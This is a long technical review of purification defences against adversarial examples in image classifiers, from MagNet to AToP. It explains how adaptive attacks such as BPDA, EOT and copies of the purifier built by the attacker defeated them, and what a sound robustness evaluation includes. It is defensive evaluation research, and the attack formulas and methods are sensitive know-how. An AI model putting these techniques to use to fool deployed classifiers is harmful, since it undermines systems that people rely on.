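MagNet, a well-known autoencoder defence that Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen introduced in 2017, failed even in the oblivious setting. It trains an autoencoder to reproduce clean images and passes every input through it. Its detectors reject images that the autoencoder reproduces badly. An attack succeeds only if the image gets past the detectors and the classifier still mislabels the autoencoder's output.

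Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the bare classifier with EAD, a variant of Carlini and Wagner's attack that minimises

c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁

The last term is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixel values, and β sets its weight. At each step, EAD resets any change no larger than β to zero and reduces the others by β. If β is 0.1, a change of 0.06 disappears and a change of 0.40 becomes 0.30. The attack therefore concentrates its changes on the pixels that matter most.

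At its best setting, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack got past MagNet with 10% of MNIST images and 52% of CIFAR-10 images. EAD succeeded with 90.2% and 79.8%. To strengthen MagNet on MNIST, Lu and colleagues added two detectors and used a larger autoencoder, which reduced EAD's best success rate to 66.3%. On CIFAR-10, a larger autoencoder raised EAD's best success rate to 93.7%.

The EAD attack worked best at medium confidence margins. Lu and colleagues explain that the autoencoder no longer reliably corrects adversarial images made at these margins, but the images are not yet unusual enough for the detectors to reject.

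There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. Lu and colleagues trained their own MagNet because they could not reproduce the strong results reported for the original, which may therefore have been harder to fool. EAD also made larger changes in L2 terms, about six times as large on CIFAR-10 at its most successful setting. And the success rates are the best from a range of confidence margins. An attacker who didn't know about MagNet could not tell which margin to choose, but could submit several versions of the same image. Carlini and Wagner had already broken MagNet in 2017, but they relied on knowing that the defence used an autoencoder, whereas EAD does not use that knowledge.

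## What happens when the attacker takes the defence into account?

An informed attacker targets the defended classifier, C(G(x)), instead of C alone. If G is an ordinary neural network, this requires no new method. G and C together form one longer network, and the attacker computes its gradient with the chain rule:

∇ₓL(C(G(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(C(u), y), where u = G(x)

The last factor is the gradient of the bare classifier's loss at the purified image u. The matrix J(x) contains the derivative of each output pixel of G with respect to each input pixel. Multiplying by its transpose converts the gradient with respect to the purified image into a gradient with respect to the input. Standard software for training neural networks computes this product automatically, and Gu and Rigazio had already attacked their own autoencoder this way in 2014.

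Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker builds an adaptive attack only after the defender has fully specified the defence. A defender who changes the purifier after testing it against such an attack therefore has to test it again with a new one.

### APE-GAN and HGD

Carlini and Wagner tested APE-GAN in 2017 with the code its designers had released. They used their own L2 attack and changed only the loss, replacing the classifier's raw scores for the adversarial image, Z(x′), with its scores for the image after APE-GAN's generator had processed it, Z(G(x′)). They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and chose each target label at random from the incorrect ones. The attack succeeded on every image. When the same kind of attack targeted the classifier alone, APE-GAN had kept the error rate to 1.5% on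 MNIST and 30.5% on CIFAR-10.

A 100% success rate means little by itself, because this attack has no limit on the size of the change and can keep enlarging it until it works. The size of the change is more informative. On MNIST, APE-GAN raised the mean L2 distortion by 6%, from 2.04 for the bare classifier to 2.17. On CIFAR-10, it raised it by 67%, from 0.43 to 0.72. But even a change of 0.72, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, would alter each by only about 3.3/255, well below the common limit of 8/255.

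Carlini and Wagner also compared the images before and after purification. The attacked images were on average 4.3 from the originals, and APE-GAN's outputs were 5.8 from them, so the purifier had moved the images further away. In their examples, faint lines that the attack had drawn became more pronounced in the output. (They don't say which images these averages cover, and 4.3 is well above the mean distortion they report for either dataset.)

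An even simpler attack defeated HGD. Athalye and Carlini ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier, using the code and trained weights that HGD's designers had released. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% at 4/255, and they could also make the defended classifier give any randomly chosen wrong label, with 100% success. Liao and colleagues had measured 75.2% accuracy at the same budget under oblivious attacks. The released model may differ in detail from the one they tested, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. Athalye and Carlini add that Uesato and colleagues had separately found HGD ineffective.

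### What if the purifier has no useful gradient?

PGD works on HGD because every step of the denoiser has a usable slope, but some purifiers contain steps without one. Suppose a purifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10. Values of 102 and 102.1 both become 100, so the slope is zero and the gradient gives the attacker no direction.

Athalye and colleagues solve this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real purifier when computing the classifier's output, but substitutes a smooth function with similar behaviour when computing the gradient. A purifier's output should look much like its input, so the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose slope is 1. The matrix J(x) then drops out:

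∇ₓL(C(G(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(C(u), y), where u = G(x)

In the rounding example, suppose the classifier's loss rises as this pixel gets brighter. The attacker raises the input from 102 to 103, then to 104. The output stays the same until the input passes 105, then jumps to 110. Each step uses a slightly wrong gradient, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

The attacker must replace the purifier with the identity function only when computing the gradient. If he also replaced it when computing the output, he would be attacking the classifier alone, as in the oblivious attack. Athalye and colleagues report that this was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, which adjusts an image to make it more probable under a generative model trained on clean images.

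PixelDefend's designers had reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255. They dismissed attacks on the whole system because the gradient would have to pass through a very long computation. BPDA avoided that computation and reduced accuracy to 9%. (Athalye and colleagues used a newer version of the generative model, so this was not an exact copy of the original system.)

Random steps cause another difficulty. If the purifier crops each image differently every time, an attack computed for one crop may fail on the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several random draws:

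∇ₓ E[L(C(Gᵣ(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(C(Gᵣᵢ(x)), y)

Gᵣ is the purifier with random choices r, and n is the number of draws per step. The perturbation has to work on average over the purifier's random choices. Athalye and colleagues found that 10 draws were enough for one randomised classifier, while *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) describes a test that used 500 draws against a randomised defence.

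An attacker can combine BPDA and EOT, as Athalye and colleagues did against two transformations proposed by Guo and colleagues. One drops random pixels and fills them in smoothly, and the other rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images. Both are random and neither has a usable gradient. Guo and colleagues' strongest defences had kept accuracy above 60% on ImageNet, but the combined attack reduced it to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered.

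### Defense-GAN held up better, for an odd reason

Defense-GAN searches for the latent code z whose generated image g(z) is closest to the input. An attacker who follows the gradient through 200 search steps has to multiply 200 matrices. If each shrank the gradient by only 10%, less than a billionth of it would remain, and if each enlarged it by 10%, it would grow almost 200 million times. Samangouei and colleagues considered this instability a strength. In their white-box FGSM test on MNIST, one classifier's accuracy was 94.7% with 25 search steps and 98.8% with 200, which they took as evidence that a longer search is more robust. But a longer search would produce the same figures if it only made the attacker's gradient worse.

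Athalye and colleagues first avoided the search entirely. They looked for adversarial images among the pictures that g can generate, by minimising

‖g(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(g(z))

over z, where ℓ is low when the classifier gives a wrong label. The gradient passes through g only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. They ran 50,000 steps per image, which took less than a minute, and succeeded every time. The mean distortion was only 1.46 times what the bare classifier required.

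Defense-GAN depends on its generator producing only clean-looking digits that the classifier labels correctly, but some of its digits are adversarial. If an attacker submits one of these, a perfect search of the generator's outputs would return it unchanged, and the classifier would mislabel it.

However, Defense-GAN's search is imperfect. Given one of these images, it usually ends at a slightly different one, and the attack fails. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the real system using BPDA, with the identity function in place of the search. This reduced accuracy to 55%, and the largest L2 change among the successful attacks was about 4.0. Without the defence, the average change needed to fool the classifier was 1.45.

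Of the seven defences they broke in this study, Defense-GAN was the only one they did not break completely. The 55% accuracy was measured against one attack, and a better approximation of the search might lower it. The figure also applies only to MNIST, since Defense-GAN had not been shown to work on CIFAR-10. The remaining accuracy comes partly from errors in the search, so improving the search could make the system easier to attack.

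### MagNet and the attacker's own copies

The tests so far gave the attacker the purifier's weights. Meng and Chen (2017) designed MagNet on the assumption that the defender can keep them secret. Each detector uses an autoencoder AE and rejects an image x when the distance ‖x − AE(x)‖ between the image and the autoencoder's copy exceeds a threshold τ. They set τ on clean images, so that on MNIST each detector would wrongly reject at most 0.1% of them. For CIFAR-10 they added detectors that compare the classifier's probabilities for x and for AE(x), and reject the image if the two differ too much. Images that pass go through another autoencoder, the reformer, and then to the classifier.

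MagNet's detectors are meant to catch large perturbations, and its reformer to remove small ones. On MNIST, MagNet handled at least 99% of images correctly under nine of ten oblivious attacks, and on CIFAR-10 between 76% and 100%. A rejected attack counts as a correct answer in these figures, so they can't be compared with the accuracies of APE-GAN or HGD. Under FGSM on CIFAR-10, MagNet scored 99.9%, although its accuracy on clean images was only 86.8%.

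Meng and Chen then gave the attacker the reformer's weights and removed the detectors, because the attack they used could handle only one network at a time. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%. Meng and Chen didn't expect to prevent this. They argue that any classifier that makes mistakes on unusual images has adversarial images, and that adding a purifier only produces another imperfect classifier.

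To counter an informed attacker, MagNet makes its purifier unpredictable. It trains eight purifying networks, called reformers, with a loss term that favours different outputs, and picks one at random for each test. When the attacker computed the adversarial image on one reformer and MagNet used another, accuracy was usually above 90%. When MagNet picked at random from all eight, accuracy was about 81%.

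That 81% is close to what the random choice of reformer alone would produce. The attacker's reformer matches MagNet's one time in eight, and accuracy is then about 0%. The other seven times, accuracy averages about 92.5%, so overall accuracy is about 7/8 of 92.5%, or 81%. The test assumes that an attacker would prepare for only one of the eight reformers, although he could prepare for more.

Carlini and Wagner prepared for many. They didn't use MagNet's weights. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for a small change that fooled all of them at once:

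‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Rⱼ and Dⱼ are the attacker's own reformers and detectors. The second term is low when the classifier gives every reformer's output the chosen wrong label, and the third is low when every detector accepts the image. Summing the losses over many possible reformers is much like EOT, except that the sum is over defences the attacker has built.

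They also made their copies stricter than the real system. The copied detectors rejected 1% of clean images, while MagNet's rejected 0.1%, so an image that passed the copies was likely to pass the original. The attack ran for 10,000 steps and succeeded on 99% of MNIST images and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. Mean distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. MagNet's code didn't include the CIFAR-10 version, so Carlini and Wagner built it from the paper's description. The CIFAR-10 result may depend on details they had to fill in.

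### NRP has had a weaker test

Naseer and colleagues considered an attacker who knows NRP's training data and method but not its weights. They trained two substitute purifiers with different designs, placed each in front of a ResNet, and computed attacks on each purifier and ResNet together, using BPDA and a blurred gradient. They then transferred the images to six other classifiers protected by NRP. At a budget of 16/255, between 16% and 30% of the attacks succeeded. Without NRP, the same kind of attack, computed on the ResNet alone, fooled those classifiers 48% to 78% of the time.

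This attack resembles the one on MagNet but is much weaker. It used one substitute purifier at a time instead of 32 autoencoders, and ran for 10 steps instead of 10,000. The attacker also lacked the target classifier's weights, which Carlini and Wagner had.

The attack also seems to have gained little from knowing about NRP. Against one of the six classifiers, an Inception-ResNet with ensemble adversarial training, the two informed versions succeeded 16.1% and 18.8% of the time. In the main comparison by Naseer and colleagues, an attack computed on the same ResNet without any purifier succeeded 17.8% of the time against that classifier with NRP in place. Either the information is useless or the attack isn't exploiting it, and the results for MagNet make the second explanation more likely.

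No independent published test seems to compute an attack through NRP's own weights. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (2022) reports higher success rates against classifiers protected by NRP, but it transfers perturbations from separately trained autoencoders. NRP is an ordinary differentiable network, so such a test would be as simple as the one that broke HGD. NRP's accuracy under that test is unknown, but *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* reports that earlier pre-processing defences lose robustness under white-box adaptive attacks.

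### Which attacker should a defender worry about?

Designers and evaluators disagree about how much an attacker is likely to know. Meng and Chen make the most careful case for assuming less. They compare MagNet to a cipher, which stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. MagNet's key is the choice of autoencoder. If an attacker cannot predict that choice, and an image that fools one autoencoder rarely fools another, the attacker has to find an image that fools them all.

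Their argument is reasonable, but its second condition failed. An attacker can train his own autoencoders on similar data, and they resemble MagNet's closely enough that his adversarial images also work against MagNet, whereas trying the wrong key on a good cipher reveals almost nothing about the right one. Meng and Chen had warned that their good results might only mean that existing attacks were too weak.

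Athalye and Carlini object more strongly to tests with an oblivious attacker. Carlini and Wagner originally defined this extremely weak attacker only to show that some defences failed even against it. Many earlier schemes already withstood oblivious attacks, and any serious attacker would consider the possibility of a defence. Athalye and Carlini say that even an attacker without access to the defence's weights should be assumed to know that it exists. In their experience, defences that fail white-box tests also tend to fail when the attacker knows less.

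Athalye and colleagues say that a credible threat model should at least let the attacker know the network's design and training method and submit images to the system. It should also allow any reasonable amount of computation. If an attack takes one second against one defence and ten against another, the extra time doesn't make the second defence more robust.

The evaluators have the stronger argument for the purifiers discussed here. HGD's designers published its weights, so a company that used that model couldn't keep them secret. The MagNet result shows that keeping a purifier's weights private may not help much when the attacker has the classifier and can train copies of the purifier.

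Some attackers have neither the classifier nor the purifier and don't know how the defender trained them. Oblivious and transferred attacks are relevant in this case, and a purifier may make the attacker's work harder. But this protection depends on secrecy, and it can disappear if the weights leak or someone builds a good enough copy.

### What a sound test includes

Surviving one adaptive attack doesn't show that a defence is robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences published at leading machine learning conferences. Almost all the designers had tried their own adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence using existing techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

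The first step is to attack the whole system, including every preprocessing step, with a method as close as possible to plain gradient descent. Tramèr and colleagues added complications only when a simpler attack failed, partly because the failure of a simple attack is easier to diagnose. When a defence had many parts, they looked for the one or two that mattered and concentrated on those.

The attack's loss must also be "consistent", meaning that a higher loss brings the attacker closer to a wrong label. An attack that maximises the pixel error between the purifier's output and the original image, for instance, could fail to fool the classifier. When HGD was trained with the logit loss, its outputs were further from the originals than the attacked images were, but the classifier still labelled most of them correctly.

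Even a good loss can defeat a particular search method. Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying several, with enough steps and restarts, including methods that use only the system's scores or final labels and need no gradient at all. Athalye and colleagues list signs that the gradient is misleading the attacker:

- **One-step attacks beat iterated ones.** The iterated attack has probably got stuck.
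- **Attacks with less information beat white-box attacks.** A white-box attacker could always run the weaker attack, so he should never do worse.
- **Unlimited changes don't succeed every time.** An attacker who may alter the image without limit should reach 100%.
- **Random search finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss.** They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
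- **A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.** The attacker has strictly more options, so success should increase.

Samangouei and colleagues' original results for Defense-GAN showed two of these signs. On Fashion-MNIST, attacks computed on substitute classifiers did more damage than a white-box attack with the same budget. Athalye and colleagues also point out that Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the strongest defended model less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on the size of the change. Samangouei and colleagues had run that attack for only 100 steps.

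A tester who uses several attacks should combine the results image by image. Suppose one attack succeeds on half of the test images and another succeeds on the other half. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker can try both on every image, so the true robust accuracy is 0%. The tester should also try a range of budgets, up to changes so large that accuracy should reach zero. If it never does, the attack needs fixing before its results at small budgets can be trusted.

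A program can't carry out these tests unaided. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences, and *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) repeats their advice to design each attack by hand. One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but a defence may survive testing only because the tester hasn't found the right attack.

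## Why do these networks fail, and does training them against attacks on the whole system help?

APE-GAN and HGD failed against informed attackers largely because of how they were trained, rather than their architecture. An attacker can treat the defended classifier C(G(x)) as a single classifier that maps pixels to a label. The defence works only if this combined classifier gives the right label for every permitted change to an image, but G is usually trained for a different goal.

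### Average error and worst-case error

The usual training looks for the G that minimises

E[ℓ(G(A(x)), x)]

Here A(x) is the attacked version of x, which the defender computes against C before training starts, ℓ is a pixel or feature loss, and E is the average over the training images. To withstand an informed attacker, the defender would have to minimise

E[max L(C(G(x + δ)), y)], with the maximum over all δ where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

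In the first objective, A(x) stays the same however G changes. In the second, the attacker picks the worst δ for each image after seeing G. Any change to G's weights can change which δ is worst, so the defender has to recompute the attacks throughout training. The second objective is the same as in adversarial training, except that C's weights are frozen.

A low average error doesn't guarantee a low worst-case error. Suppose, for illustration, that for every image, one in a thousand permitted perturbations gets past G. A random perturbation then succeeds 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who can find one that works always succeeds. At a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number values, which gives about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted images. The training pairs include only one or a handful of these per photograph, and training doesn't search for the ones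 an informed attacker would choose. G may still handle them, because networks do generalise to inputs they haven't seen.

### Attacked, or a clean image of the other class?

The linear classifier from the earlier example gives a clean image a score of 2, and an attack at 8/255 lowers this to −2.8. Suppose, again as an invented example, that a clean image of the other class also scores −2.8. G must then produce an output for an image with that score, which could be either the attacked image or the clean one.

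If G raises the score by 4.8, it repairs the attacked image but gives the clean one the wrong label, and if it leaves the score unchanged, the clean image keeps its correct label but the attack succeeds. G therefore needs information other than the score to determine the image's true class. This is the classification problem again, and G has to solve it under attack because the attacker can also change whatever pixels G relies on.

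This doesn't rule out a robust G, because a person can usually still see what an attacked photograph shows, so the image still contains the information needed to label it. The exception is when two clean images from different classes are within twice the attack budget of each other. The same attacked image can then come from either one, and no G can be right in both cases. But protecting the label is as hard as robust classification. If G succeeds, C(G(x)) is a robust classifier. Conversely, given a robust classifier, you can build a robust purifier that predicts the input's class and returns a stock photograph of that class.

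### What an attack leaves behind

Against oblivious attacks, G can avoid this problem by learning to recognise the attack. FGSM moves almost every pixel value up or down by exactly ε. In a patch of clear sky where three neighbouring values are 120, 120 and 121, an attack at 8/255 might produce 128, 112 and 129. Clear sky rarely has jumps like these, so G can learn to smooth them out without using the rest of the picture. Other attacks leave different patterns: PGD's changes vary in size, and JSMA leaves most pixels unchanged.

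A classifier trained on FGSM images could take the same shortcut. Ho and Vasconcelos reproduce results for one such CIFAR-10 classifier, which was 91% accurate both on clean images and under FGSM, but only 7% accurate under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 0% under DeepFool. It was also 91% accurate under iterated FGSM, so testing with more steps of the same attack would not have revealed the problem.

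An MNIST classifier gives a stranger example. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN*, trained it on PGD attacks with a budget of 0.3, as a baseline for their own defence. Its accuracy was 99.9% under attack at 0.3, 85.7% at 0.15 and 5.0% at 0.45. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can make every change that is allowed at 0.15, so the true accuracy at 0.3 can't be above 85.7%. The network had apparently learned to recognise changes of the size it was trained on. The stated step size of 1 would explain this. With pixel values from 0 to 1, every step overshoots the budget, and the projection then sets nearly every change to exactly +0.3 or −0.3, as in FGSM. (The step size could also be a misprint, in which case the cause is less clear.)

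Training G on FGSM sometimes helps against other attacks too. Ho and Vasconcelos trained one version of their inverse network, DISCO, on FGSM-attacked images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It reached 86.2% on CIFAR-10 under oblivious AutoAttack, slightly more than the version trained on PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. But whatever attack the defender trained on, an attacker who follows the gradient through G can search for changes that G does not correct.

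### ATGAN: attacking the generator and discriminator together

The obvious remedy is to train on attacks against the whole system. Wang and colleagues do this in their adversarially trained GAN, ATGAN. Its discriminator has two outputs, one that separates clean images from G's outputs and one that predicts the image's class. The second output serves as the classifier, so there is no separate C. Each training step has three parts:

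1. PGD searches for the δ that maximises the classification loss of generator and discriminator together, with both sets of weights fixed.
2. The discriminator learns to classify clean images and G's outputs correctly, and to tell the two apart.
3. G learns to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies correctly and takes for clean images. A perceptual loss also keeps the outputs close to the originals.

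Wang and colleagues compared ATGAN with adversarially trained classifiers of the same design as its discriminator. The clearest gain was on SVHN, a set of small photographs of house numbers. With training and testing both at 8/255, ATGAN's accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 57.9% for the plain classifier. A 1,000-step attack reduced ATGAN's accuracy to 64.2%, but Wang and colleagues don't report the same test for the plain classifier.

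On CIFAR-10, ATGAN trained at 8/255 scored 58.8% under 7-step PGD and 56.0% under 1,000 steps. It did worse than the plain classifier at every test budget. The version trained at 2/255 looked better, scoring 67.8% at a test budget of 8/255, compared with 60.4% for the plain classifier.

There are good reasons to doubt that last comparison. Training against weaker attacks shouldn't give more protection against strong ones, and ATGAN's accuracy fell only to 64.6% when the test budget rose to 14/255. The test attack took seven steps of 2/255, so it could barely reach the edge of that budget. Wang and colleagues ran the 1,000-step check on the version trained at 8/255, not this one. They did not use AutoAttack or include clean accuracy in their tables.

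### Purifiers that undo adversarial training

In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues kept the purifier and classifier separate. They put APE-GAN, HGD and NRP in front of a ResNet-18 already adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, then ran PGD for 40 steps at 8/255 with full access to both networks. The last column shows results for the same kind of attack with a different loss.

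| In front of the classifier | Clean images | PGD | PGD, different loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.4% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| APE-GAN | 82.5% | 27.4% | 30.7% |
| HGD | 82.6% | 7.9% | 10.2% |
| NRP | 82.4% | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| JATP | 83.7% | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| JATP, trained together with a classifier | 82.5% | 43.9% | 43.0% |

All three older purifiers made the classifier much easier to fool, and HGD removed most of the benefit of adversarial training. The test used a smaller version of Naseer and colleagues' NRP, retrained for CIFAR-10, but its 13.7% still suggests that NRP's design is no safer than HGD's once the attacker has the weights.

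An oblivious test, in which the attack doesn't take the defense into account, can give the opposite impression. In one such test, Ho and Vasconcelos put DISCO in front of an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 35.0% to 50.6%.

Zhou and colleagues then retrained APE-GAN and HGD on attacks against the whole system, keeping each purifier's original loss. Both became more robust, but neither recovered all the accuracy lost by adding the purifier. Zhou and colleagues conclude that G itself is too easy to disturb. In one of their tests, the average L1 distance from the original images was 7.5 for the attacked images and 18.7 for the purified ones.

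Their own method, joint adversarial training (JATP), therefore changes the loss as well. For each batch, it looks for the perturbation that most changes the features the frozen classifier computes from G's output. Like NRP's training attack, the search doesn't use the label. G then learns from three losses:

- **Pixel loss:** the L2 distance between G's output and the clean original.
- **Classification loss:** a penalty when the frozen classifier gives G's output the wrong label.
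- **Feature loss:** the squared difference between the classifier's features for the purified attacked image and for the purified clean one. It has more weight when the classifier is unsure about the clean image.

JATP scored 41.7% under attack, slightly less than the 43.3% that a G returning its input unchanged would have scored. The robustness in this experiment therefore came from the classifier, and training on the whole system kept the purifier from doing much harm. Zhou and colleagues used adversarially trained target classifiers throughout, so their results don't show that JATP can protect an ordinary one.

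### AToP: fine-tuning a purifier through an ordinary classifier

In *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024; not the InvGAN team) tried the harder case of a frozen classifier that had received only ordinary training. Their purifier, G, starts as a network already trained by another GAN-based method to fill in missing parts of images. The main version of the defence adds Gaussian noise to the input and blanks out random patches, then G restores the image for the classifier.

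Lin and colleagues then fine-tune G with the loss

critic loss + pixel loss + 0.1 × max L(C(G(t(x + δ))), y)

where t stands for the random damage. The attack inside the maximum targets the whole system, though they approximate it with FGSM.

AToP uses a discriminator, but the gain from fine-tuning doesn't seem to depend on it. AToP also fine-tunes an autoencoder that another team had trained with a reconstruction loss. On CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack at 8/255, fine-tuning raised the autoencoder's accuracy by 14.5 points, from 44.7% to 59.2%, and the GAN-based purifier's by 13.3 points, from 59.6% to 72.9%. The added classifier loss is common to both.

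It is unclear whether G learns to restore the clean image. The printed formula uses the attacked image x′, not the clean original, both as the critic's example of a real image and as the target of the pixel loss. Taken literally, the formula trains G to reproduce the attacked image, and only the classifier loss pushes it towards the right label. The text describes the pixel loss as restoring the original, but also says that G may rebuild the perturbation as long as the classification stays correct.

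The random noise also helps to stop G from specialising in FGSM. Lin and colleagues tested a version that only blanks out patches, using a ResNet-18 classifier. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy under FGSM from 16.6% to 92.0%, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD was only 36.7%. When noise was added too, the fine-tuned purifier scored 89.8% under FGSM and 84.6% under PGD. The caption describes these as attacks on the classifier, so they may be oblivious. The gap between FGSM and PGD did not appear on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the version without noise scored 40.6% under FGSM and 45.1% under PGD.

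### How strong was the test of AToP?

AToP's 72.9% under AutoAttack came with 90.6% accuracy on clean images, but AutoAttack may be the wrong test of a purifier's robustness. *ADBM*, a paper on diffusion-based purifiers, reports that PGD was significantly stronger than AutoAttack when both used the full gradient and EOT, which averages over the purifier's random choices. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), a later paper by AToP's lead author, finds that purifiers do better under AutoAttack and adversarially trained classifiers do better under PGD with EOT. A comparison that uses AutoAttack alone therefore favours the purifier.

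The way AToP trains G could also make the attacker's gradient misleading. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a similar setup, in which a differentiable network trained in front of a frozen classifier became unusually resistant to gradient attacks without losing accuracy on the original data. The paper presents evidence that the gradient had become uninformative and discusses what this means for attack packages such as AutoAttack. Nobody has shown that this happened in AToP, but its published tests don't rule it out.

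Lin and colleagues did run PGD with EOT, though with an L2 budget of 1.0 and a ResNet-18 classifier. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

| Damage to the input | Clean, before | Clean, after | 20-step PGD with EOT, before | 20-step PGD with EOT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanked patches | 93.4% | 93.4% | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| Noise and blanked patches | 84.2% | 90.0% | 63.1% | 68.8% |
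| Noise and four masks that together cover the image | 76.0% | 80.0% | 26.2% | 41.6% |

Fine-tuning helped in every row, but in the main version it added less than 6 points under attack, whereas adding noise to the blanked patches had already raised accuracy by 48 points. Most of AToP's measured robustness therefore comes from random damage rather than from training on the whole system. Lin and colleagues write that they used BPDA, replacing the purifier's gradient with 1. This apparently applies to these results too, so exact gradients could lower the figures. For diffusion-based purifiers, *FlowPure* (2025) reports accuracies of 43% or less on CIFAR-10 when the attacker has full gradient access.

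### DISCO's claim to withstand an informed attacker

Ho and Vasconcelos did not train DISCO against attacks on the whole system, but they report that it withstands attackers who know about it. Under one such attack, BPDA, a VGG16 classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.2% with one copy of DISCO and 57.8% when each image passed through five copies in a row. They report that these results are 46.8 and 57.4 points higher than the best earlier purifier's.

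Those margins probably come from a mistake with units. The graph shows the earlier defences at 0.05, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.42 on a percentage scale. PixelDefend's value is 0.09, but Athalye and colleagues had measured its accuracy under BPDA at 9%, so the older figures look like fractions. If they are, the best earlier purifier scored 42%, not 0.42%, and DISCO's lead is about 5 points with one copy and 16 with five.

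BPDA was also an odd choice as the only adaptive attack in the main experiments. It was designed for purifiers without a usable gradient, but DISCO is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker can run PGD directly through it, as Athalye and Carlini did with HGD. Stacking copies of DISCO may make the identity function a worse approximation of the purifier, which would raise accuracy under BPDA without making the system more robust. Independent re-tests of DISCO are hard to find, so its accuracy under exact gradients is still unclear.

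Ho and Vasconcelos also suggest choosing the number of copies at random for each image, but their own figures show no benefit from this. If the defender picks one, two or three copies with equal probability and the attacker always prepares for two, accuracy is 55.3%, 52.0% or 59.8% respectively, an average of 55.7%. A defender who always used three copies would have kept at least 57.2% accuracy against every version of the attack they tried.

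They also point out that attacking takes far longer than defending. With ten copies, one attack took 2.94 seconds and purifying an image took 0.09 seconds. But three seconds per image is little time for a determined attacker.

### Is it better than adversarial training?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences mainly by accuracy under AutoAttack. Lin and colleagues compare AToP with adversarially trained classifiers listed there, all at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 rows exclude classifiers trained on extra data.

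| Dataset and network | Adversarially trained: clean | Adversarially trained: AutoAttack | AToP: clean | AToP: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% | 65.2% | 90.6% | 72.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 88.7% | 66.6% | 92.0% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 77.0% | 44.4% |

AToP's two rivals on CIFAR-10 date from 2021, and newer ones may match it. Its CIFAR-100 rival dates from 2023, and AToP leads it by less than 2 points. Lin and colleagues measured robust accuracy on only 512 images, which gives a standard error of about 2 points. Ho and Vasconcelos list what appears to be the same adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 at 63.4%, not 65.2%, so the choice of test images alone can change a result by almost 2 points.

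The best evidence for AToP is its performance on attacks that a classifier wasn't trained on. With a ResNet-50, it scored 71.2% under AutoAttack at 8/255, 73.4% under the L2 version with a budget of 1, and 56.4% under a spatial attack. A classifier adversarially trained on L-infinity attacks scored 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%. The doubts about AutoAttack apply here too, but randomly damaging the input plausibly makes a defence less dependent on the type of attack.

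Training on the whole system also removes much of what made purifiers attractive, because it requires computing new attacks throughout training. HGD was trained on attacks computed only once. ATGAN trained on CIFAR-10 for 80,000 steps of 128 images each, about 205 passes through the training set, and each step required a new seven-step attack through both networks. AToP needs less computation because it starts from a trained purifier and uses FGSM. Fine-tuning on 1,000 images took 62 seconds, so one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 52 minutes. Lin and colleagues tried the same with a diffusion model and needed 144 minutes per 1,000 images, or about five days per pass.

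The purifier also becomes more closely tied to a particular classifier. ATGAN trains its own classifier, so it can't protect an existing one. AToP leaves the classifier unchanged, but G learns from that classifier's gradients and needs labelled images. JATP transfers more easily between classifiers. Zhou and colleagues trained it with one adversarially trained ResNet-18 and used it with three others. Accuracy under PGD was within about 2 points of what each classifier achieved alone. They found that the pixel loss mattered most for this transfer. But using JATP this way still requires an adversarially trained classifier, which is slightly more robust without the purifier.

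## Do randomised and diffusion-based purifiers hold up better?

Most of AToP's measured robustness came from random damage to the input, and some purifiers rely on such damage almost entirely. The best-known is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It adds random noise to the attacked image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model.

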